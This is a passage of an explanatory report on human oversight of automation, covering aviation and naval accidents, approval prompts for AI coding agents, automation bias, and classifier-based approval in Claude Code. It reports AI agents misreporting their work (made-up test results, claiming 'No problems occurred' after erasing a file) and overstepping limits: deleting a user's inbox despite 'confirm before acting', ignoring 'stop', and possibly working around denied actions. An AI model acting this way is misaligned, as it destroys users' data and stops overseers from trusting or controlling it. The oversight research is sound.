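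On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning that the wings might be about to lose lift. The left and right instruments also showed different airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. Later in the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots didn't fully reverse the last few pushes.

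The shaking column suggested that the nose was too high, and the instruments suggested that the airspeed was unreliable, though nobody can know exactly what the pilots believed. The urgent problem was that the stabilizer kept forcing the nose down. The pilots could have stopped it with two cutout switches that disconnected its electric motor. Using the switches on the control wheel was the more natural response, and it seemed to work, but it stopped the stabilizer for only five seconds at a time.

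Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A more severe rating would have brought stricter safety requirements. Boeing based its assessment on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
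- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but its engineers made the stabilizer move without simulating a cause, such as a faulty sensor. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose fell, but the pilots did not get the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor would produce. Boeing therefore learned how pilots responded to the trim problem alone, while the crews of the real flights had to identify it among several others.

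The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It cited research indicating that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. The NTSB saw a parallel with Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. French investigators found that the crew could not quickly diagnose blocked airspeed probes from the failure messages that appeared one after another on the display.

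Boeing's analysis covered the trim system but took the pilots' response for granted. That response depended partly on the alerts, which Boeing could change, so the response belonged inside the system boundary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, made the same mistake. Its guidance stated that "it is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce control forces. FAA rules required alerts to be intelligible even when several appeared at once, but the agency did not clearly direct manufacturers to consider multiple alerts when they made assumptions about pilots.

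In Boeing's defence, another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier and landed safely. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again for the rest of the flight. The controls were therefore sufficient, but even this crew used them only after several nose-down pushes, and the NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the agency had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its finding doesn't settle how much they were to blame.

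After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew seems to have used them, but by then the stabilizer was out of position. The switches stopped MCAS without moving the stabilizer back, and they also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the stabilizer motor was on again about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two short corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

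### USS John S. McCain

At 05:19 on 21 August 2017, in the crowded Singapore Strait, the captain of the American destroyer John S. McCain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. He ordered the crew to move speed control to the lee helm, the station beside the helmsman. Five minutes later the ship collided with a tanker, the Alnic MC, and ten sailors died.

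The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, released that autumn, describe how a watchstander (a crew member on duty) moved the steering to the lee helm along with the speed control, without anyone on the bridge realising it. The helmsman couldn't steer and reported a loss of steering, but the Navy found, "Steering was never physically lost." The transfer had also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to turn left.

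The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. It had two propeller shafts, with throttles that could move together or separately. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the watchstanders had accidentally separated the throttles during the transfer, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft stayed at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left, into the tanker's path.

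| Person | What he believed | What was true | Command that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmsman | The ship had lost its steering | The lee helm was controlling it | Nobody gave the right rudder needed to stay on course |
| Lee helmsman | He was slowing the ship | He was slowing one shaft of two | An order to slow down made the ship turn faster |
| Captain | The crew had moved only the speed control | They had moved the steering too | He dealt with a steering failure instead of returning control to the helmsman |

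The crew of the destroyer John S McCain did not press the emergency override button on the console. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019; conclusions reprinted in *PassageMaker*) found that doing so would have restored control of the steering and would likely have prevented the collision.

The console also made the mistakes easier to commit and harder to notice. The crew was using a backup manual mode, which let one station take the steering without the other's agreement. A different mode would have guarded against that, according to the NTSB's summary of its findings, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The NTSB also criticized the touch-screen throttles because they "deprived the lee helmsman of tactile feedback", according to the military news site Task & Purpose. With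 two physical levers, he might have felt that one was further forward than the other.

The Navy and the NTSB drew different boundaries. The Navy's report listed three causes, all on the ship: the bridge team lost awareness of the situation after making mistakes with the controls, it didn't follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and the watchstanders didn't know the system well. The report noted that all the navigation and propulsion equipment was working properly. The NTSB agreed that the steering hadn't malfunctioned, but found that the console's design had made the errors more likely. It named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures.

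The NTSB's conclusions describe no formal safety assessment of the console, so there is no list of assumptions to compare with Boeing's. In practice, the Navy assumed that crews could transfer control correctly. But the written procedures on the bridge didn't explain how, and the training didn't ensure that watchstanders could do it. The lee helmsman in particular was also acutely tired. An analyst who treated "the crew transfers control" as a reliable step would have missed these problems.

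The NTSB recommended keeping such ships in computer-assisted steering modes except in emergencies. The Navy planned to reinstall physical throttles, starting in summer 2020, on all destroyers of this class that had the touch-screen console, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019).

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

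AI coding agents run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for approval first. The approval prompt usually shows the text of the command, but the user has to work out what the command will do to her files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a string of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched the file for the result. The user could approve it, or approve it and tell Codex not to ask again about the editing command it contained, which is a much broader permission than changing one word. A short command can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

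Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes, allowing more than one per report.

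| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The AI model, for example by pursuing the wrong goal | 168 |
| The software that runs the model's commands | 218 |
| The user's review | 105 |
| – The user had let the agent act without asking | 80 |
| – The prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

The last two rows add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both. These figures can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. They probably also exclude harm that users never noticed. An AI agent assigned the labels using definitions that the researchers developed by hand on 100 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output.

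The 80 users who had turned approvals off never saw a prompt, so a better one wouldn't have helped them directly. Zhong and colleagues argue that it might have helped indirectly, because people turn approvals off when they face hundreds of uninformative prompts. That is plausible, but the counts don't test it, and some users might turn off even excellent prompts to save time.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they make these decisions. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, the true rates of carelessness may be higher.

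About three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and nearly all were more willing to let an agent read things than change them. These are sensible rules of thumb, but users can apply them only if they know which requests will write or delete, and they can't learn that from a script's name.

Agents can also cause the confusion about modes and labels seen on the McCain. One interviewee was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the requests stopped but the work continued, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. "Deny" had blocked one action, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate controls for the two.

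A developer who counts the user's approval as a safeguard makes a boundary error similar to Boeing's. The developer assumes that the user understands the command, but her understanding depends on a prompt that the developer designs. If the agent later wipes a folder, the log will record that a human approved the command.

### What a usable display shows

Before approving or stopping an action, an overseer needs to know what the action will do, whether anyone can undo it, and what evidence there is apart from the machine's output.

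An insurer can state the effect of a denial in one sentence: "If nobody releases this claim by 17:30, the patient will receive a letter refusing $900 for her scan." This is more useful than "Status: flagged", and it includes what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

The effect of a computer command is harder to state, because the same command can do different things on different machines. Zhong and colleagues solve this by running the command first. Their system, YoloFS, holds every change in a separate store, lists the files the agent added, altered or deleted, and leaves the originals alone until the user accepts the changes. The agent sees a similar list after each command. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects. They missed it in the other three, where the changes seemed to fit the task. A user could still reject those changes,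 but only if she noticed what the agent had missed.

Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm could be undone, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action and how, with stronger warnings if she can't. YoloFS holds an agent's changes for later review, but deleting those changes won't make a password secret again once the agent has read it, so the system asks before it allows access to sensitive files. The insurer's screen should likewise show that a denial is only partly reversible, since a late payment won't bring back a cancelled scan.

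An agent's summary of its own work is a poor check on that work. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Users seem aware of the risk, since 62.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. A list of changed files from the filesystem is better evidence because the agent doesn't write it.

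On the 737 MAX, the second sensor could have served as an independent check. It disagreed with the faulty one throughout the Lion Air flight, but MCAS acted on a high reading from either sensor alone. The reason the insurer's reviewer sees for a flag comes from the model itself. After the vendor's update, that reason might be "billing code doesn't match diagnosis", which would sound convincing but be wrong. She could check it against the doctor's notes. Comparing this week's count of flags from the hospital with last week's might also show her that the model had changed.

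### When more information makes review harder

More information does not always help overseers. The 737 MAX crews had plenty of information, some of it accurate. Airspeed and altitude readings did differ between instruments, and pilots need to know that. The NTSB therefore recommended designing displays to make clear which action is most urgent when several alerts appear together, rather than reducing the number of alerts.

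Agents can produce far more text than a cockpit. Many display their reasoning as they work, and 42.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes skimmed or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said that following it too closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Yet 57.9% of respondents wanted permanent records of what agents had done. These answers are compatible because people can search a record after something goes wrong without reading all of it as it appears.

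Salerno and colleagues asked volunteers what they do and want, but didn't measure whether those who saw more information caught fewer mistakes. The research that the NTSB cited concerns emergencies, which are far more stressful than reviewing claims. This evidence is still a good reason to put the most important information first, but not to withhold the rest. The insurer's reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each claim, so the effect of the denial, the deadline for stopping it and the relevant line of the doctor's notes should fit on the first screen. The model's full explanation can be one click away.

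## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

A reviewer with a clear display, a working release button and plenty of time can still approve something she should have stopped. Such mistakes can have several causes that need different fixes, though managers tend to put them down to carelessness.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. A reviewer at the insurer makes an error of commission if she signs a denial because the model flagged the claim, although the doctor's notes show that the insurer owes the money. She would make an error of omission if she also sampled the 8,800 claims that the model passes and overlooked a fraudulent bill because it had no flag.

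Habituation is the weakening of a response with repetition. A reviewer may study the first flag of the morning and barely look at the hundredth, even if her opinion of the model hasn't changed.

Rare faults would be hard to catch even for a reviewer with neither problem. Suppose the vendor improves the model until only one flag in 1,000 is wrong. The reviewer notices 80% of the wrong flags and mistakenly releases 2% of the claims that the insurer was right to refuse. In 5,000 flagged claims, she finds four of the five wrong flags but also wrongly releases about 100 claims. If her manager complains about the 100, she will probably release fewer claims and miss more of the five wrong flags.

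Researchers can detect automation bias by comparing people's decisions with and without the machine's output, and habituation by comparing early decisions with late ones. They have to vary how often faults occur to isolate the effect of faults being rare. Few studies do more than one of these.

### Why automation leaves people the hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to operators. Because operators no longer do the easy parts, they get less practice for the difficult ones.

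Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator has to take over if the automatic controls fail. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people are slower to recall knowledge they rarely need. But operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

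Watching for failures is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect failures for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

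Bainbridge's most troubling point is that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person monitoring it can't tell which of its decisions are wrong. She called the monitor's job "an impossible task".

The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to the insurer's reviewers, because they work through a queue of 1,200 flags instead of watching a quiet display, and they don't have to take over a running process in seconds. The argument about practice does apply to them. Before the insurer bought the model, reviewers would have seen thousands of ordinary bills and learned how each hospital filled them in. A reviewer hired afterwards sees only flagged claims, and may not know what a normal bill looks like from the hospital whose codes the updated model misreads. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants, which she thought were relying on the skills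 of former manual operators.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand work to an AI agent gradually lose the critical thinking and specialist knowledge they need to check the agent's work. This is a position paper, and some of the evidence it cites is preliminary or self-reported.

The "impossible task" is more feasible if the monitor knows something the computer doesn't. A reviewer can't compare a claim with millions of past ones better than the model can, but she can call the hospital for information the model doesn't have.

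### Catch rates and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people distinguish cases that need a response from cases that don't. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. It requires two numbers:

- **Catch rate:** the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops.
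- **False alarm rate:** the share of right outputs that she stops by mistake.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate can each mislead on their own. If the insurer's reviewers released all 1,200 flagged claims, their catch rate would be perfect, but the insurer would pay 1,080 claims it didn't owe. If they released none, they would raise no false alarms but catch no wrong flags. The override rate, the share of all outputs that a reviewer changes, can also mislead. Reviewers who released 120 claims at random would have an override rate of 10%, the same as the share of flags that are wrong, but on average only 12 of those claims would be the right ones to release.

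The theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called her sensitivity, from the amount of evidence she wants before she acts, called her criterion. A common measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If someone stops right and wrong outputs equally often, d′ is zero. The table imagines three teams that each get through all 1,200 claims.

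| Team | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Wrong denials stopped, of 120 | Correct denials released, of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases when in doubt | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 96 | 108 |
| Releases only when sure | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 60 | 18 |
| Releases at random | 10% | 10% | 0 | 12 | 108 |

The first two teams are equally good at spotting wrong flags. The insurer could get either team to decide as the other does simply by sending it new instructions. Which approach it should prefer depends on how bad a wrong denial is compared with a wrong payment. Raising d′ is harder because the reviewers would need better information, more time or more training.

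Software that approves actions faces the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default used to ask its user before it ran commands or changed files. Its "auto mode" replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a program that decides which actions to allow. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the classifier's two stages. The first, designed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. The second rechecks more closely whatever the first has blocked. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The dangerous set contained only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine misses.

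### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for customers on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment on how well people review permission prompts.

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

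Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would therefore have stopped only six more than the classifier did alone, and 110 would still have got through.

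The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, though tiredness could have the same effect. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, perhaps by clicking faster. Habituation to the session's prompts can't explain most of the failures, because even early in a session testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

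Anthropic also found that in normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% in the company's earlier post. That rate could be appropriate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. But people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which a user can compare with what she wanted done. People who reject that many plans are presumably reading them, though the 39% doesn't measure the share of unsafe plans they catch, because a user may reject a safe plan if she prefers another approach.

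Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

There are good reasons not to take the 13.6% as a general measure of human review. Anthropic was defending a product change that lets its agents work longer without interruption. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. But they knew they were being watched, which might have made them more careful than usual.

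The experiment also gives no false alarm rate for the humans. If the testers had refused 13.6% of harmless prompts too, their refusals would have been no better than chance. If they had refused 3%, the overall refusal rate in normal use, their d′ would have been about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. The classifier's false alarm rate of 0.4% comes from a separate sample of actions by Anthropic's staff, on an earlier version, rather than from the planted commands.

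Anthropic compared sessions from real projects that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

These results describe typical users, and careful users may review very differently. Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier post that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. In August, it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

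### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Before programmers add a proposed change to a shared project, another person usually reviews it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how people review changes proposed by AI agents. It covers 11,429 reviews on GitHub over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals. The study compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, so the results don't simply reflect strict reviewers leaving and lenient ones joining.

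Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% overall. The change is larger between the first and last tenths:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Not everyone followed this pattern. About half the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

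In the same projects, approval of the agents' proposals rose while approval of proposals written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. The agents' later proposals weren't obviously easier to review, since they were no shorter than the earlier ones.

The main alternative explanation is that the reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and the code may have improved, though Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality. If a reviewer approves 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, her approval rate would rise from 30.1% to 36.8% if the share of bad proposals fell from about 71% to 62%, with no change in how carefully she read them.

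Yu and colleagues still think habituation fits better, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly. This argument isn't decisive, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and people who approve something usually have fewer objections to write down. Reviewers also responded more slowly, with the median time from a proposal to its review rising from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise to proposals waiting longer in the queue, but they couldn't observe how long anyone spent reading.

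Usage data for Claude Code are similarly ambiguous. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users may have become complacent, or they may have learned which tasks the agent does well. Telling which would require knowing how many faults users missed when they were new and after they gained experience, which seeded errors could help measure.

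### Doctors with a failing heart-sound classifier

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) reports a randomised trial in which 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers knew the right answer for every recording. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

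The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. They then edited its advice so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. This requirement is a form of cognitive forcing, a popular remedy for automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

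On the first ten recordings, the AI made one mistake and the participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct advice, depending on how often they caught the mistake. On the last ten, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they rejected its advice. They did this 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

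Giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice didn't help. On the last ten recordings, people who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. The answer-first group's initial answers hadn't become significantly less accurate during the experiment. Once the AI had deteriorated, those initial answers were better than the group's final ones, so people were changing correct answers to wrong ones after they saw the advice. With 24 people in each group, this is better evidence that cognitive forcing can fail than that it does harm.

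Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence fell before they saw the advice and before their trust in the AI fell. This was a fairly reasonable response to what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI will be right about 89% of the time. A doctor who defers to the AI is reasoning well from an inaccurate figure, and asking her to write down her own answer first does not correct it.

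Few participants realised the number was wrong. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

The experiment was artificial. The doctors had no patient to examine, and the AI always deteriorated in the same order. Schlicker and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the bad advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Doctors in a clinic might have more clues, but a real malfunction might be much subtler than being wrong ten times in a row.

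Earlier medical studies also found that wrong advice can mislead physicians. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of incorrect advice. In another study it cites, physicians interpreted heart tracings far less accurately with wrong advice than with none.

### Call screeners who overruled wrong scores

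De-Arteaga and her co-authors found that people did better at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave screeners a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

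The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done up to December 2017.

Screeners investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked only because of the glitch. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right, because more than half of the investigations in the underestimated group led the agency to open a case, compared with 15% in the other group.

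The screeners had paid attention to the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the cases in which the correct score would have made investigation mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

The result for wrongly mandatory cases is encouraging but modest, since screeners still investigated most of them. They overruled 43% of the wrong labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. That would imply a low d′ if overruling a correct label always counted as a false alarm. But a screener can have a good reason not to investigate a high-risk family, such as another recent investigation, so d′ doesn't fit this case very well. "Wrong" here also means only that the score differed from what the tool should have displayed, and the correct score could still be wrong about the child.

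### Why the screeners did better

The reasons for the difference are partly guesswork, because the settings differed in at least four ways and nobody has run these experiments changing one condition at a time.

| | Testers and commands | Doctors and heart sounds | Screeners and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence besides the machine's output | Little beyond the command itself | The recording | The call and the county's records |
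| Frequency of errors | One planted command per session | From 10% to 100% of outputs | Most scores correct or nearly so |
| Stakes | None outside the test | None for a patient | A child's safety and a family's privacy |
| Practice | Professional testers on an unfamiliar project | Nearly half had no professional experience | Trained to decide before the tool existed |

Independent information probably mattered most. The glitch corrupted the numbers that went into the score, but the screeners could still see the correct records and had the details of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the result. The doctors also had independent evidence and used it in their first answers, but they gave it up when the AI disagreed. An overseer therefore needs access to independent evidence and grounds to believe it.

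The testers may have missed the dangerous command partly because it was the only one. Rarity can't explain the doctors' mistakes, because by the end all the advice they received was wrong. But the doctors had been led to expect errors 4% of the time, and people may respond more to the error rate they expect than to the actual rate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that screeners would behave differently with hypothetical calls. However, high stakes alone aren't enough to ensure good oversight, as the crash in Tempe showed.

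The evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. The screeners had learned to read the records without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well, a concern Bainbridge also raised. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results, but their study had only 11 experienced doctors, too few to settle the matter.

The insurer's reviewers have independent evidence in the doctor's notes, but they can use it properly only if they have the 12 minutes a careful review takes. The insurer could also tell them the model's recent error rate at each hospital, instead of quoting the vendor's figure from before the update.

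To preserve the reviewers' skills, the insurer could adapt Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If each of the eight reviewers spent half an hour a day on ordinary claims with the model's output hidden, together they would review 20 of those and 220 flagged claims a day, instead of 240 flagged claims. They would then catch an average of 22 wrong denials a day instead of 24. The insurer would have to decide whether the practice was worth sending two more wrong letters every evening.

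## Where to place human decisions in chains of AI agents

The insurer's model makes one judgment about each claim, which a reviewer can check. An AI agent instead plans and takes a series of actions through software tools, using each result to choose the next action, and it may hand parts of the task to other agents. An agent dealing with a flagged claim might read the bill, request the doctor's notes, correct a billing code, recalculate the payment and write to the patient.

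Small risks add up over a long chain. If each step has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful step in n steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 10% for 10 steps, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. A person who approves every step lowers these figures only if she notices the harmful ones. If she caught 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the chance that a harmful step gets through in 50 steps would fall from 39% to 35%. She would have to catch about 90% to lower it to 5%.

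The steps in a real chain of agents aren't independent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes errors that spread because each agent accepts the previous one's output as valid. It cites a study of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

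If errors cluster like this, fewer chains go wrong, but each one that does has errors at many steps. In the extreme case, where one bad plan spoils all 50 steps, only 1% of chains would contain any harm. A check on the plan would then be far more useful than a check on any later step.

### Five places for a person

The table compares five ways to involve a person in a task of 50 steps.

| Placement | What she sees | How often she is asked | What she can still prevent or undo |
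|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | One proposed action at a time | 50 times | That action, and earlier ones if they are reversible |
| Approval of a plan | The intended steps | Once, or again if the plan changes | Everything when she approves, but little afterwards unless she can interrupt |
| Gate before irreversible or external actions | An action about to take lasting effect | A few times | That action and most of the work before it |
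| Advance limit | Types of action, with no particular case in view | Once, before the work starts | Whatever the limit forbids |
| Review by another model, with a person as fallback | Actions that the model refers to her | Rarely | Those actions, but not harmful ones that the model has already allowed |

A person who approves every step can miss what the steps do together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. Each action may be acceptable alone, and the approver may have forgotten the file by the time she sees the email.

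A plan shows how the steps fit together, and users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands. But a plan can go out of date. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an approval may cover an earlier version of an action than the one the agent carries out. The facts behind the approval may also have changed. Surapani and colleagues therefore consider broad approval at the start weak, because nobody yet knows which actions will follow, and recommend checking again when the agent acts.

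When the gate comes before irreversible actions, the person decides later, after the agent has settled the details. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that uses coding agents to help scientists run computing jobs. The agents can read logs and edit files inside the user's project without asking. They need the user's confirmation to submit a job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where the files that control the agents' permissions may be.

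A gate's designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents in companies, the system cancels the action or keeps it on hold if a request goes unanswered. If the action went ahead instead, the gate would become a veto window.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

Setting a limit in advance takes little time, but something outside the agent has to enforce it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts an incident reported by Fast Company in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Reid and colleagues, citing her own post, identify her as Meta's alignment director and say the agent deleted all her emails.

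Her instruction was text for the agent's model to interpret. Nothing outside the agent seems to have checked whether she had confirmed a deletion before it went through. Surapani and colleagues argue that a limit needs an independent control that can block an action whatever the model proposes. They accept that training can make models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but this only makes such actions less likely.

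For an inbox, the mail service could refuse any deletion the owner has not confirmed, or the agent's login could lack permission to delete. The stop command also needs to work independently of the agent. A button that revokes the agent's access to the mailbox would work even if the agent misread or never processed the message "stop".

### Rules that left the decision open

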